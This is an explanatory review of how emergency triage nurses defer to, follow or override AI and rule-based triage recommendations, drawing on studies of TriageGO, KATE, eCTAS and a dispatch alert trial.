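# Automation dependency and clinician deference to AI recommendations in emergency triage

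## How emergency triage works and where automated scores enter

Triage means sorting patients by how urgently they need care as they arrive at an emergency department. A nurse usually does it and records the result as an acuity level, most often a number from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent). Departments sort patients because they cannot treat everyone at once. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) puts emergency department visits in the United States at more than 145 million a year, with demand far exceeding supply.

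Some hospitals now give triage nurses decision support software, which computes a recommended acuity level from fixed rules or a trained model. The nurse still assigns the level herself, but she may defer to the software, meaning that she adopts its recommendation because the software made it, whether or not it is right. Deference helps a patient when the recommended level reflects a danger that the nurse missed. When the recommended level is wrong, a nurse who defers assigns the wrong level too, and one who rarely has to judge alone may in time judge less well. Few studies have examined these effects directly in triage. Much of the evidence comes from other settings, such as radiology, endoscopy and prescribing, and applies to triage only by analogy.

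### From the door to an acuity level

A hypothetical 71-year-old woman walks into an emergency department with abdominal pain that began that morning. The triage nurse first checks her skin color, breathing effort and pulse quality. The nurse then asks when the pain started, how bad it is, what other illnesses she has and what medicines she takes. The woman rates her pain at six out of ten. Next, the nurse measures her heart rate, blood pressure, breathing rate, temperature and oxygen saturation. Her heart rate is 108 beats per minute, and the other measurements are normal.

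Triage takes a few minutes. In *The Diagnostic Evaluation of the SINEH Cardiopulmonary Triage Scale*, it averaged 2.4 minutes and never took more than five for the 145 patients with chest pain or breathlessness. *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications* puts the time available to nurses in China at three to five minutes.

In an American hospital the nurse would almost certainly turn what she has learned into a level with the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), which 94 percent of the country's emergency departments use according to the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023). The current version, the fifth, has four decision points, which the nurse takes in order:

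- **A.** Does the patient need an immediate lifesaving intervention, such as assisted ventilation or a blood transfusion? If so, level 1.
- **B.** Is the situation high-risk, is the patient newly confused, or is she in severe pain or distress? If so, level 2.
- **C.** How many different types of resource will she need before someone can admit, discharge or transfer her? None gives level 5, one gives level 4, two or more give level 3. All blood and urine tests together count as one resource and a scan as another; tablets and crutches count as nothing.
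- **D.** Are her vital signs outside the limits? For an adult these are a heart rate above 100, a breathing rate above 20 or an oxygen saturation below 92 percent. If so, the nurse reconsiders whether to assign a more urgent level.

The woman clearly does not meet the test at point A. Point B is less clear. Under the handbook, nurses should consider level 2 for any pain of seven or more, but it is not automatic. A patient with a broken bone and pain of ten can wait with ice and a painkiller if blood flow and sensation in the limb are intact. The woman's pain is a six. But older people with abdominal pain have more bowel obstructions and more mesenteric ischemia (a loss of blood supply to the gut), and one study cited in the handbook found under-triage, meaning a less urgent level than the condition warrants, in 31 percent of patients with abdominal pain and in 52 percent of those over 80.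 If the nurse goes on to point C, blood tests and a scan count as two resources, so the woman would be level 3. At point D, her heart rate of 108 is a reason for the nurse to reconsider, but the algorithm does not settle the choice between level 2 and level 3, so two competent nurses could choose differently.

A Canadian nurse would use the Canadian Triage and Acuity Scale (CTAS), which starts from the complaint. She picks "abdominal pain" from a standard list, then applies modifiers, some general (breathing, circulation, consciousness, temperature, severity of pain) and some specific to the complaint. Each level has a target time for a physician to see the patient: immediately for level 1, then 15, 30, 60 and 120 minutes for levels 2 to 5. Acute abdominal pain rated six out of ten suggests level 3, with a target of 30 minutes. The Manchester Triage System, common in Britain and elsewhere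 in Europe, has about fifty flow charts, one for each kind of problem. The nurse reads down a chart from the most dangerous signs to the least and stops at the first one the patient has. That sign determines the patient's color category and maximum wait, which ranges from zero to 240 minutes. The Emergency Severity Index (ESI) sets no such times, which the Emergency Nurses Association considers a major difference.

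Even when a triage level sets no time limit, it shapes the rest of the visit. Patients at levels 1 and 2 go to the front of the queue for immediate evaluation. Those at levels 4 and 5 often go to a fast-track area, where staff treat minor problems quickly and sometimes without a bed. Level 3 patients wait, and they make up 50 to 70 percent of all patients, according to an article in ACEP Now (2023), a publication of the American College of Emergency Physicians, by two developers of one of the tools described below. A 20-year-old with chest pain can then hold the same place in the queue as patients at far higher risk (ACEP Now, 2023). For the 71-year-old woman, the choice between levels 2 and 3 matters most.

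### How often nurses assign the wrong level

The largest measurement of human triage comes from Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*. They compared the triage levels nurses assigned with what then happened to patients in 5,315,176 adult visits to 21 Kaiser Permanente emergency departments in Northern California between 2016 and 2020. A panel of five emergency physicians and three emergency nurses wrote the definitions of under-triage and over-triage. A level 3 patient counted as under-triaged if they later needed a critical treatment such as ventilation or certain emergency drugs. A level 2 or level 3 patient counted as over-triaged, meaning given a more urgent level than their condition warranted, if they used fewer than two resources. The panel checked the automated definitions against 200 charts, and reviewers agreed with them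 in 96 percent of cases.

By this measure, nurses mistriaged 32.2 percent of visits, under-triaging 3.3 percent and over-triaging 28.9 percent. They placed 65.9 percent of the patients who turned out to need critical treatment at level 1 or 2, and the rest at less urgent levels. Examples include a patient with septic shock placed at level 3 and a stroke patient who needed clot-dissolving drugs placed at level 4.

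The one-in-three figure relies on hindsight. Nurses cannot foresee every test and treatment a patient will need, and some patients deteriorate after triage without having shown any sign of it. The over-triage count is also too high because the hospitals' records did not reliably capture stitches or specialist consultations. Sax and colleagues left both out, although the ESI counts each as a resource, so a patient with a cut who needed only stitches was correctly a level 4 but may appear in the data as over-triaged. Under stricter definitions, which exclude near misses, the rates fall to about 1.1 percent of visits for under-triage and 7 percent for over-triage. Earlier studies that used other definitions found mistriage rates under the ESI from 12 to 45 percent. All of these results predate the fifth version of the ESI, so the error rate under the current rules may differ.

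Triage errors seem to be common and to follow patterns. Under-triage rates differed threefold between hospitals. Black patients had an 18.5 percent higher relative risk of under-triage than White patients. People taking insulin or a sulfonylurea, a drug that lowers blood sugar, had a 30 percent higher risk of under-triage than others. A patient's use of these drugs is usually listed in their electronic record, where software can find it but a nurse with three minutes may not.

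### Rules and trained models

Older triage decision support programs follow rules that people wrote. eTRIAGE, which clinicians in Edmonton developed in the early 2000s, and eCTAS, which Ontario introduced across its hospitals, both put CTAS on a screen. The nurse picks the complaint, the program displays the modifiers for it, and her answers determine the level. The same entries always give the same level, and a nurse who doubts the result can trace it to the entry that produced it. These programs make the use of the scale more uniform, but they cannot correct a weakness in the scale itself.

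A trained triage model is a statistical model fitted to records of earlier visits and applied to each new patient. Researchers have published many more of these models than hospitals have installed. The eight studies included in *Artificial intelligence in emergency department triage* (Kim, Nam and Lee, 2025) mostly tested their models on old records. Two American products, TriageGO and KATE, have moved well beyond that kind of testing, and they compute different things.

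TriageGO began at Johns Hopkins and now belongs to the diagnostics company Danaher. Levin and colleagues, several of whom work for the company, describe how TriageGO reaches a triage level.

1. The nurse triages as usual and enters what she has learned. The model takes the patient's age and sex, how she arrived, her chief complaint and five vital signs (heart rate, breathing rate, oxygen saturation, temperature and systolic blood pressure). From the electronic record it adds her active medical problems.
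2. Algorithms trained separately for each hospital estimate three probabilities: that she will need critical care, defined as admission to intensive care or death in hospital; that she will have surgery in an operating room within 12 hours of leaving the emergency department; and that the hospital will admit her at all.
3. The software compares these with thresholds. A high enough probability of critical care or emergency surgery produces a recommendation of level 1 or 2. Below that, the probability of admission sorts patients into levels 3, 4 and 5.
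4. Within seconds the recommended level appears on the nurse's screen with an explanation in words. The explanation rests on Shapley values, a method from game theory that divides a prediction among the inputs according to how much each one moved it. For the woman of 71 it might name her age and her heart rate.
5. The nurse accepts the level or records another, though at most hospitals no more than one step away, as an emergency physician who helped to develop the tool told Brooks (2024), in *Ongoing Education, Outcomes-Focused Reviews Remain Key to Lasting Gains in Triage Accuracy*.

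Two features of this design are relevant to deference. First, the inputs do not include how the patient looks. If the nurse noticed gray skin and a hunched walk, neither the probabilities nor the explanation reflects it, and she could read a fluent sentence about age and heart rate without realizing that anything is missing. Second, setting the thresholds means choosing which errors to accept. If the hospital or the vendor lowers the critical-care threshold, more patients get level 2, so fewer dangerous cases are missed but more people move ahead of others without needing to. Levin and colleagues do not report the threshold values.

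KATE, from the California company Mednition, estimates the ESI level itself. It uses the intake form, the nurse's notes and the patient's record, according to TechTarget's *Using AI to support nurses managing ED triage*. In that article, a manager at UMass Memorial Medical Center gives the example of a patient with a fever who does not mention that he has sickle cell disease. The software can find the disease in his record and alert the nurse that he is at higher risk than most people with a fever. TriageGO shows the nurse a number for every patient before she commits to her own, while KATE runs in the background and mostly notifies her when its assessment differs from hers. *AI and triage redesign*, a Becker's Hospital Review article that Mednition sponsored, says the notice appears when the nurse's documentation and chosen level do not match the patient's risk. An earlier Becker's report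 says it appears when the software arrives at a different level.

Mednition also has a partnership with the Emergency Nurses Association, which writes and owns the ESI, and one of the four contributors to the ESI handbook works at the company. The handbook's estimate that nurses are right only about 43 percent of the time at decision point B comes from a 2021 paper by Ivanov and colleagues, which the same contributor co-wrote. These ties don't make the estimate wrong, but an independent one would carry more weight.

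The spread of these tools by 2026 is known only roughly. In March 2024 Brooks counted more than 20 health systems using KATE. Mednition's *Adventist Health Approves Systemwide Adoption of KATE* put it in 16 hospitals of one Californian chain by 2021, and Becker's Hospital Review's *UMass Memorial expands AI triage tool to 5 more hospitals* reported a later expansion to seven emergency departments in Massachusetts. In August 2026 a vendor program for hospitals began offering KATE to its members, according to George's *APS Welcomes New Vendor, Mednition, Inc., to Its Roster of Services* (2026). By late 2022 TriageGO was running in several Johns Hopkins hospitals and at sites in Florida and Connecticut, and was planned for Missouri, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Tool Developed to Assist with Triage in the Emergency Department* (2022). In July 2025 it was still sold only in the United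 States, according to its maker Radiometer's *Study finds that new AI-enabled tool, TriageGO, is associated with improved triage* (2025). Nearly all of these scattered counts come from people with an interest in selling the tools or defending their purchase. The United States has around 5,000 emergency departments, so trained triage models probably reach a small minority of them.

### Deference, over-reliance and under-reliance

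Once the screen shows a recommended level, the nurse either records it or overrides it by recording a different level. Since the recommendation can be right or wrong, there are four possible outcomes.

| | Nurse records the recommended level | Nurse overrides |
|---|---|---|
| **Recommendation right** | Correct acceptance | Under-reliance |
| **Recommendation wrong** | Over-reliance | Justified override |

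Over-reliance is following a wrong recommendation, and under-reliance is rejecting a right one. Deference describes why the nurse accepted the recommended level, so it can occur whether the recommendation is right or wrong. Suppose one nurse decides for herself that a 71-year-old woman is a level 3, then sees the same level on the screen. Another nurse sees the 3 first and stops thinking about the patient's heart rate. Both visits produce the same record, so the record can't show which nurse deferred.

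Hospitals can easily count the agreement rate, the share of patients whose final triage level matches the recommended one, but it mixes accepted recommendations that were right with those that were wrong. Suppose the software is right for 80 of 100 patients in each of two departments, and the nurses in both agree with it for 85. In the first department, they follow all 80 correct recommendations and 5 of the 20 wrong ones, so as many as 95 patients get the right level if every override is correct. In the second, they follow all 20 wrong recommendations and only 65 of the correct ones, so only 65 patients get the right level.

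Filling in the table requires a standard for which triage level was right. An expert can apply the ESI again to what the nurse knew at the time, or a researcher can wait for the outcome, as Sax and colleagues did. Even if the woman's scan is clean and she goes home, level 2 may still have been the right choice when she arrived. TriageGO complicates the comparison because its lower levels depend on the chance of admission, while the ESI's depend on the number of resources the patient needs. A young man who needs a blood test and an X-ray but will almost certainly go home is a level 3 by the handbook and could well be a 4 by the model. A nurse who overrides that 4 is applying her training correctly, but researchers who judged her by the model's own criterion would count the override as under-reliance.

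The table also doesn't show the direction of the error, which largely determines who is harmed. When the nurse follows a recommendation that rates urgency too low, the harm falls on her patient, who waits while an infection spreads or a stroke goes untreated. When she follows one that rates urgency too high, her patient may get some unnecessary tests, but most of the harm falls on other people. The over-triaged patient takes a bed and a physician's time in the main department, and sicker patients wait longer, as Brooks reports. This may harm nobody on a quiet night, but in a crowded department it can delay care for someone whose triage level was correct, and a chart review of the over-triaged patient would not reveal that delay. Sax and colleagues warn that efforts to reduce one error may increase the other, but they did not measure how either error affected patients. It therefore remains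 a matter of judgment how many over-triaged patients a department should accept to avoid one under-triaged patient. With a tool like TriageGO, whoever sets the thresholds has made part of that judgment before the nurse sees the screen.

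## What nurses do with computed scores in working departments

The main field study of a trained triage model took place in three emergency departments in one American health system, which introduced TriageGO one department at a time. Taylor and colleagues published the results in *NEJM AI* in 2025. They compared the 180 days before each department began using the software with the 180 days after, covering 174,648 visits in all.

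### Three departments before and after TriageGO

Once the software was running, nurses rated many more patients as less urgent. Levin and colleagues, whose economic study covers the same departments and periods, report that levels 4 and 5 grew from 23.9 to 35.4 percent of visits while level 3 shrank from 48.8 to 39.7 percent. Based on their counts, levels 1 and 2 fell from 27.3 to 24.9 percent. The number of patients at those levels barely changed, from 22,769 to 22,721, because the departments saw more people overall.

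Over the same period, identification of patients who went on to need critical care improved from 78.8 to 83.1 percent, while identification of those who needed emergency surgery did not change. Any department can catch more critically ill patients by sending more people to the front of the queue, but these three departments caught more without doing so, which makes the gain more impressive than four percentage points may sound.

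The median stay also fell from 311 to 292 minutes. After adjusting for other differences between the periods, Taylor and colleagues attributed about 16 of those 19 minutes to the software, probably because more patients now qualified for the fast track. According to Levin and colleagues, the departments handled 9.6 percent more visits without adding staff or space.

It is less clear how much of this the software caused. No one assigned departments, nurses or patients at random, so anything else that changed between the two periods could have contributed. One such change is the season, since comparing 180 days with the next 180 compares opposite halves of the year. The launches ran from May 19, 2021 to April 4, 2023, and for a department that launched in April or May, winter falls in the "before" period and summer in the "after" period. Winter brings influenza and pneumonia, and the winter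 before May 2021 also brought a large wave of COVID-19. Acuity levels could have drifted downward in such a department even if the nurses had ignored the software. Hospitals also tend to work on triage in several ways at once. UMass Memorial, for example, introduced KATE alongside other quality improvement projects, according to TechTarget.

The way TriageGO defines its levels also explains part of the shift. The software sorts patients by their chance of admission instead of the resources they need, and a nurse who accepts its recommendations will move some patients from level 3 to level 4 for that reason alone. The model also predicts critical care, so nurses who follow it should do better on that measure, but the measure leaves out some emergencies. A patient with a severe allergic reaction may need adrenaline within minutes and still go home the same day, without intensive care, surgery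 or admission.

Ontario introduced eCTAS, a program that puts the Canadian triage scale on a screen. McLeod, Grewal and colleagues (2021), in *Influence of electronic triage decision-support on hospital admission*, compared six months with the program to the same six months a year earlier, which avoids seasonal differences. The comparison covered 354,176 visits to 31 departments for 16 common complaints. With the program, nurses placed fewer patients at levels 2 and 3 and more at levels 1 and 4. Overall admissions and the time to see a physician barely changed. The share of patients who left without being seen rose slightly, from 2.8 to 3.0 percent.

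The admission rate among level 3 and level 4 patients rose, as one would expect if nurses had moved somewhat sicker people down into those groups. Such a shift might have corrected earlier over-triage or created new under-triage. McLeod and colleagues conclude that they do not know whether the new levels were more appropriate. Their result is a useful check on the American one because it shows that a screen can change many patients' levels without it being clear whether those patients are better placed.

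The American study also had company funding. Scott Levin, its last author, helped create TriageGO, and ACEP Now lists him as a senior director at Beckman Coulter Diagnostics, a Danaher company. Deaths and intensive care admissions come from hospital records and are hard to distort, but the researchers had more freedom in choosing which outcomes to report and how to group the nurses. Independent researchers have not yet repeated the analysis elsewhere.

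### Nurses who agreed often and nurses who agreed rarely

Taylor and colleagues found that nurses whose triage levels often matched the software's recommendation did better than the software would have done alone, while nurses whose levels rarely matched it did worse.

A nurse who accepted every recommendation would perform exactly as well as the software. The only way to do better on the same patients is to override it and be right more often than wrong. So the high-agreement nurses must have made a small number of good overrides, and the low-agreement nurses must have made overrides that did more harm than good. The groups differed in the quality of their overrides, so the results don't show that nurses should agree with the software more often.

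The result also doesn't show that anyone deferred to the software. Differences in skill alone can produce the pattern that Taylor and colleagues found. Suppose the only choice is between "urgent" and "not urgent", and the software is right for 80 percent of patients. Two nurses never look at the screen, and their mistakes are independent of the software's. The first nurse is right 90 percent of the time. She will match the recommendation for 74 percent of patients, because both are right for 72 percent and both are wrong for 2 percent. The second nurse is right 60 percent of the time and will match it for 56 percent. The nurse who agrees with the software more often is more accurate than it, and the other is less accurate.

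The nurses also sorted themselves into these groups. Those who agreed often may have had more experience, worked quieter shifts or seen more straightforward patients. If a hospital pressed its low-agreement nurses to accept more recommendations, their results might rise toward those of the software, but they might also stop making correct overrides. Finding out would require a trial that randomly assigned nurses or shifts to different instructions. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management* (2026) shows that random assignment is feasible at triage. It divided 18,000 patients in Istanbul among an AI-supported system, the Emergency Severity Index and the Manchester system. That design compares whole systems, though, so it doesn't isolate how nurses respond to advice.

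### Who is right when the nurse and the score differ

The best evidence on individual overrides comes from older, rule-based software. Physician's Weekly summarizes a study from the *Journal of Emergency Medicine* that covered all 229,744 adult patients at one Canadian emergency department. A program computed each patient's level on the Canadian Triage and Acuity Scale, and the nurse could change it. Nurses changed 19,566 scores, or 8.51 percent, mostly to a more urgent level.

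The researchers then grouped the changed visits by the computed level and again by the nurse's level, and counted deaths, intensive care consultations and hospital admissions in each group. Patients whom nurses put at levels 1 and 2 had these outcomes at least as often as patients whom the program put there. Patients whom nurses put at levels 4 and 5 had them less often than patients whom the program put at those levels. Better sorting would produce this pattern, whereas moving patients up at random out of caution would have added healthier patients to the top levels and lowered the rate of serious outcomes there.

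The nurses probably used information that the program lacked or applied too literally. *Impact of Pain Assessment on Canadian Triage and Acuity Scale Prediction*, which also studied 229,744 patients, explains that the computed score includes the patient's own pain rating. The program has to use a rating of eight as entered, while a nurse can compare it with how the patient is sitting, talking and breathing. eTRIAGE prompts nurses to explain an override, and *Effect of training on nurse agreement using an electronic triage system* gives examples of reasons, including a general impression of higher acuity and a pain score that does not fit the patient's presentation.

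The Canadian result covers only the scores that nurses changed. They left another 210,178 unchanged, and some of those must have been wrong. Any case in which a nurse deferred to a wrong score would be among the unchanged scores, so it can't be detected by comparing the changed ones.

Nurses in Taiwan overrode a similar program, mostly in the opposite direction. *Validation of a five-level triage system in pediatric trauma* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) covers 45,364 injured children who came to six emergency departments between 2015 and 2019. The program computed a level on a Taiwanese adaptation of the Canadian scale, and a nurse who disagreed could override it but had to record a reason. Nurses did so for 1,144 children (2.5 percent), moving 1,095 to a less urgent level and 49 to a more urgent one.

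About four in five of the children whose levels nurses changed were under three years old, and their median heart rate was 150 beats per minute, compared with 101 for the others. Small children's hearts beat fast, and faster when they are frightened and crying, so a rule that treats a fast heart rate as a danger sign will overrate many toddlers with minor injuries. An experienced nurse can see that the child is upset rather than in shock. The outcomes mostly support the nurses' decisions. Of the children whose levels they changed, 97.4 percent went home from the emergency department, compared with 94.5 percent of the rest. Nine of them (0.8 percent) went to intensive care, compared with 1.1 percent of the rest.

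The overrides also made the scale slightly better at predicting hospitalization and emergency surgery. Liu and colleagues built a statistical model from the acuity level and a few facts about the child, such as age and how the child arrived. The model ranked a hospitalized child above one who was not hospitalized 75 percent of the time with the program's levels and 77 percent with the nurses' levels. For emergency surgery, the figure rose from 84 to 85 percent. Nurses had changed so few levels that larger gains were hardly possible.

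Together, the Canadian and Taiwanese results suggest that overrides do not simply reflect a general preference for caution. Nurses moved adults to more urgent levels and small children to less urgent ones, and in both cases the new levels fit the outcomes better. This is good evidence that experienced nurses can improve on fixed rules with known weaknesses. It is weaker evidence that they can improve on trained models, which draw on a patient's medical history and may already have corrected for some of the same weaknesses. For example, a model trained on enough toddlers could learn that a heart rate of 150 is often no cause for concern at that age.

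*Enhancing triage accuracy* (Zaboli, Sibilio and colleagues, 2024) compared urgency codes given by specially trained nurses with those from the Manchester Triage System in Merano, a town in northern Italy, from June to December 2023. The two agreed very little. The nurses' codes predicted every outcome better, with statistically significant differences for hospital admission, intensive care admission and urgency as judged by physicians. These nurses had continuous training, including special courses and daily audits, so the result may not hold for an average nurse. The study also covered only one hospital, and the system it tested is a set of flow charts. In Merano, low agreement with the system went together with better triage, the reverse of the pattern in the TriageGO study.

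#### Mount Sinai's admission forecasts

A study at Mount Sinai in New York seems to suggest the opposite. In the preprint *Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions* (Nover, Bai and colleagues, 2025), 574 nurses at six hospitals recorded at the end of triage whether they expected each patient to be admitted. The researchers compared 46,912 of these predictions with those of a trained model.

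The nurses correctly predicted whether a patient would be admitted in 81.6 percent of cases, and the model did so in 85.4 percent. The nurses identified 64.8 percent of the actual admissions and the model 70.8 percent. For these comparisons, the model predicted admission when the estimated chance was 30 percent or more. With a cutoff of 50 percent, the model was right for 86.7 percent of patients, and adding the nurses' predictions to it lowered this slightly to 86.2 percent.

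The model's inputs included the acuity level that the nurse had assigned and the text of her triage note. The acuity level was among the model's three strongest single predictors, along with age and medical history. What Nover and colleagues call the model alone therefore already included most of the nurse's assessment, and her yes or no added little to it. That result does not show that the nurses had no information beyond the model's.

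The study also combined the forecasts crudely, predicting admission if more than half of the votes were for it. If the nurse and the model had one vote each, as the description suggests, both had to predict admission, so the nurse could block an admission forecast but never add one. Nover and colleagues cite earlier work by Cameron and colleagues in which nurses did worse than a scoring tool overall but better than it when they were confident. That suggests a more useful rule, which is to use the tool's forecast unless the nurse is sure it is wrong. The Mount Sinai data can't be used to test this rule because the study didn't record how confident the nurses were.

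Overall accuracy can look good in a department where most patients go home, even if staff fail to predict most admissions. Roughly one in five of the Mount Sinai patients was admitted, so predicting "no" for everyone would have been right about 80 percent of the time. Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Accuracy of Triage Nurses in Predicting Patient Admissions*, found that nurses in a community emergency department were right for 85.8 percent of patients, compared with 81.6 percent at Mount Sinai, but predicted only 36.6 percent of admissions.

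Needing admission is also different from needing urgent care. A patient with a hip fracture will almost certainly be admitted but may safely wait, whereas someone with a severe asthma attack needs treatment at once and may go home that evening. The Mount Sinai study shows that a model can help a hospital plan its beds, but not whether to use the nurse's acuity level or the software's when they differ.

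#### The cases nurses remember

Working nurses rarely see statistics like these about their own overrides and learn from cases instead. In a TechTarget article, a manager at UMass Memorial described a nurse who set aside KATE's assessment of a patient who had a seizure about 20 minutes later. The nurse concluded that the software must have detected something she had missed, and the manager said the staff were "definitely sold" after that.

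This may have been a clear case of under-reliance, although a single seizure cannot establish that. It also suggests why nurses could come to trust the software more than its record justifies, unless someone reviews the overrides that went well and the acceptances that went badly. An override that goes badly can cause a dramatic event while the nurse is still on shift, and she will remember that the software disagreed with her. An override that goes well is often forgettable, because the patient gets treatment early and doesn't deteriorate. When a nurse accepts a wrong recommendation, the harm may appear hours later on another ward, where nobody connects it with the triage screen.

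### Cardiac arrest alerts in Copenhagen

Advice can also change very little. The clearest example is a randomized trial in emergency telephone dispatch, where staff, as in triage, must judge urgency within minutes from incomplete information. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested a model that analyzed emergency calls in Copenhagen. Every second it estimated the probability that the patient had suffered a cardiac arrest, and when the probability passed a threshold it could show the dispatcher an alert. About 70 percent of the dispatchers were nurses and the rest paramedics.

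The researchers randomized 5,242 calls that the model flagged as possible arrests. For about half of them, the alert appeared on the dispatcher's main screen, and for the others the system recorded the alert but hid it. The analysis covered the 654 eligible calls in which a national registry confirmed an arrest. Dispatchers recognized 296 of 318 arrests (93.1 percent) with the alert and 304 of 336 (90.5 percent) without it, a difference that chance could explain. The alert did not speed up recognition, which took about 1.7 minutes in both groups, although on average the alert came about 20 seconds before that.

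In 22 calls, a correct alert was on the screen and the dispatcher still did not recognize the arrest. This is under-reliance, but the dispatchers had good reason to be skeptical, because about 82 percent of the alerts were false. Someone who learns that most alerts are wrong will probably start to ignore them.

Whether dispatchers should have obeyed every alert depends on how much harm false alerts cause. Blomberg and colleagues estimate that if dispatchers had done so, they would have recognized 54 more arrests over the study period and sent out 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens. That is about 28 extra ambulances for each extra arrest recognized, and 2.7 percent more ambulances overall. Many people would accept that trade for a condition that kills within minutes, but the dispatchers, who had to decide call by call, did not follow every alert.

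The trial couldn't rule out a modest benefit. The researchers designed it to detect an improvement of ten percentage points, but the dispatchers without alerts already recognized 90.5 percent of the arrests, so the largest possible improvement was 9.5 points.

The trial is only an analogy for triage. Dispatchers cannot see the patient, and the Copenhagen model alerted them only when it suspected one particular emergency. TriageGO recommends a level for every patient, and most of its recommendations are probably unremarkable. A dispatcher could also ignore an alert by doing nothing, while a nurse who rejects a recommended level has to record a different one. Triage nurses might therefore follow advice more readily than the dispatchers did. Still, the trial shows that an accurate model can fail to help when staff don't act on it, so a hospital cannot infer a tool's effect on patients from its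 accuracy.

### Why the agreement rate does not measure deference

Hospitals and researchers often treat agreement between nurses and a triage tool as a sign that the tool works. *An Integrative Review of Automation Integration in Emergency Nursing Practice* (2026), for instance, cites agreement of 76 to 92 percent between AI recommendations and expert nurses as evidence of more consistent triage. Such agreement is evidence about the tool when the expert judges independently, but it is much weaker evidence when the nurse has already seen the recommendation, because she may be deferring to it.

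Two departments can have the same agreement rate even though one triages more accurately than the tool and the other less accurately. Suppose that in each department the tool assesses 1,000 patients and gets 100 wrong, and nurses override 80 of its recommendations. Suppose also that nurses always pick the correct level when they override a wrong recommendation.

| | Department A | Department B |
|---|---|---|
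| Agreement rate | 92% | 92% |
| Overrides of wrong recommendations | 60 | 8 |
| Overrides of right recommendations | 20 | 72 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 40 | 92 |
| Patients with the wrong level at the end | 60 | 164 |

If the nurses had accepted every computed score, 100 patients would have had the wrong triage level. Department A's nurses reduced that number to 60, while Department B's raised it to 164. Raising agreement with the scores in both departments would help Department B but could harm Department A.

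The table still doesn't show how much nurses deferred to the software. Some of the 40 wrong recommendations that Department A's nurses accepted may match triage levels the nurses had already chosen themselves. Those nurses need better triage training, while nurses who dropped a correct level for the software's wrong one need help using the software.

To tell the two groups apart, a hospital would have to know what the nurse thought before she saw the recommendation. TriageGO's usual workflow doesn't capture that, because the recommendation appears before she records a level of her own. A real measure of deference would need four things for each patient:

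- the level the nurse would have given without help, recorded before the recommendation appears;
- the recommendation exactly as she saw it;
- the level she finally recorded;
- a judgment of the correct level by someone who doesn't know the other three.

With these, a researcher can count how often the nurse switched after first disagreeing with the software. The tool helps when she switches from a wrong level to a right recommendation, and does harm when she switches from a right level to a wrong one. Even then, some switches will have a good reason, such as when the explanation on the screen reminds the nurse of an illness she had overlooked. Having to write down a first level may also make her think harder than usual, so the study could find less deference than exists in ordinary work.

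The Copenhagen trial suggests a way around that last problem. A hospital could let the software compute a level for every patient but hide it for a random half. Suppose the nurses' levels match the software's wrong recommendations 30 percent of the time when the recommendations are hidden and 60 percent of the time when they are visible. Nurses would then be making the same mistakes unaided 30 percent of the time, and the additional 30 percentage points would be over-reliance caused by the display. This method cannot identify which nurse deferred for which patient, but it measures the effect on the department without changing how nurses work. In laboratory experiments, researchers can also plant errors in the advice, which no hospital could do with real patients.

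Judging the correct triage level is hard because an expert who reviews the chart has roughly the same information the software had. If the nurse overrode the recommendation because the patient had gray skin and could barely stand up straight, but she didn't write that down, the expert will tend to agree with the software's recommendation. Reviewers would therefore count some of the best overrides as mistakes. Having a second nurse assess the same patient in person, as in the eTRIAGE research that compared duty nurses with study nurses, avoids this problem but costs far more than a chart review.

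### How triage changes the outcomes used to judge it

Many of the studies above use outcomes such as intensive care, admission or death as their standard instead of expert judgment. Outcomes are easier to count, but the acuity level affects them because it determines how soon a patient is treated, and early treatment can prevent a bad outcome. Suppose the 71-year-old woman with abdominal pain gets a recommendation of level 3, and the nurse overrides it to level 2. A physician sees her quickly, finds the start of a serious infection and gives her antibiotics, and she recovers on an ordinary ward. Because she never needed intensive care, a study that uses intensive care as its standard would count the override as unnecessary. If the nurse had accepted level 3 and the woman had become critically ill in the waiting room, the same study would have counted level 2 as the correct level.

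The bias can also favor the nurse. Physicians see the acuity level, and a patient marked as level 2 may get more tests, closer monitoring and a greater chance of admission than the same patient marked as level 4. In the Canadian study, two of the three outcomes were admissions and intensive care consultations, which physicians decide on. A nurse who moved a patient up could have made those outcomes more likely, which would have helped make her override look right. In Taiwan, physicians worked from the nurse's final level, although they could find the computed one in the triage notes. If the physicians in Merano knew the nurse's code, it could have influenced their judgment of urgency, which Zaboli and colleagues used as one of their standards.

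Knowing the triage level is less likely to influence clinicians in ways that affect whether a patient dies than in ways that affect other outcomes, but deaths are rare. Of the 45,364 injured children in Taiwan, 79 died in the hospital, and only one of them was among the 1,144 whose level a nurse had changed. One death is too few to judge those overrides.

Trained models have the same problem because they learn from the same records. If nurses gave some group of patients levels that were too low, and those patients then got fewer tests and admissions, the records will make the group look healthier than it was. A model fitted to those records may recommend low levels for similar patients. When a nurse accepts such a recommendation and the patient again gets little attention, the new record appears to confirm both the recommendation and the nurse's decision.

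Randomly showing the recommendation for some patients and hiding it for others would solve part of this. The two groups would be alike at the start, so if fewer patients died or became critically ill in one of them, the display would be the likely reason. A hospital could then learn whether its patients are better off when nurses can see the score. It still wouldn't know whether a nurse was right to override the score for a particular patient.

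## How deference arises

Experiments come closer than hospital records to showing how clinicians respond to wrong advice. The experiments described here tested radiologists, dermatologists, pathologists and other clinicians, but none involved emergency triage, so their results apply to it only by analogy.

Most explanations of deference concern automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated cue instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. Aviation researchers described it first, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects physicians' reasoning. A nurse can also defer because she has good reason to think the software is usually right, and an observer may be unable to distinguish this from automation bias.

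### Following wrong advice and missing what the software missed

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the clinician follows wrong advice. For example, a 66-year-old man whose main abdominal artery is leaking comes in with back pain and normal vital signs, and the software recommends level 4. The nurse has noticed that he is sweating and can't keep still, which would normally worry her, but she records level 4.

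In an error of omission, the clinician misses something because the software did not flag it. According to TechTarget, KATE includes a feature for spotting early sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An 80-year-old woman might arrive with a urinary infection but no fever, and no alert appears. The nurse is reassured and doesn't ask the woman's daughter whether her mother is more confused than usual. A count of accepted recommendations would not include this error, because the nurse did not accept one.

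A tool's design probably affects which error is more common. TriageGO always recommends a level for the nurse to follow. A nurse using KATE may come to interpret the absence of a notice as agreement with her decision.

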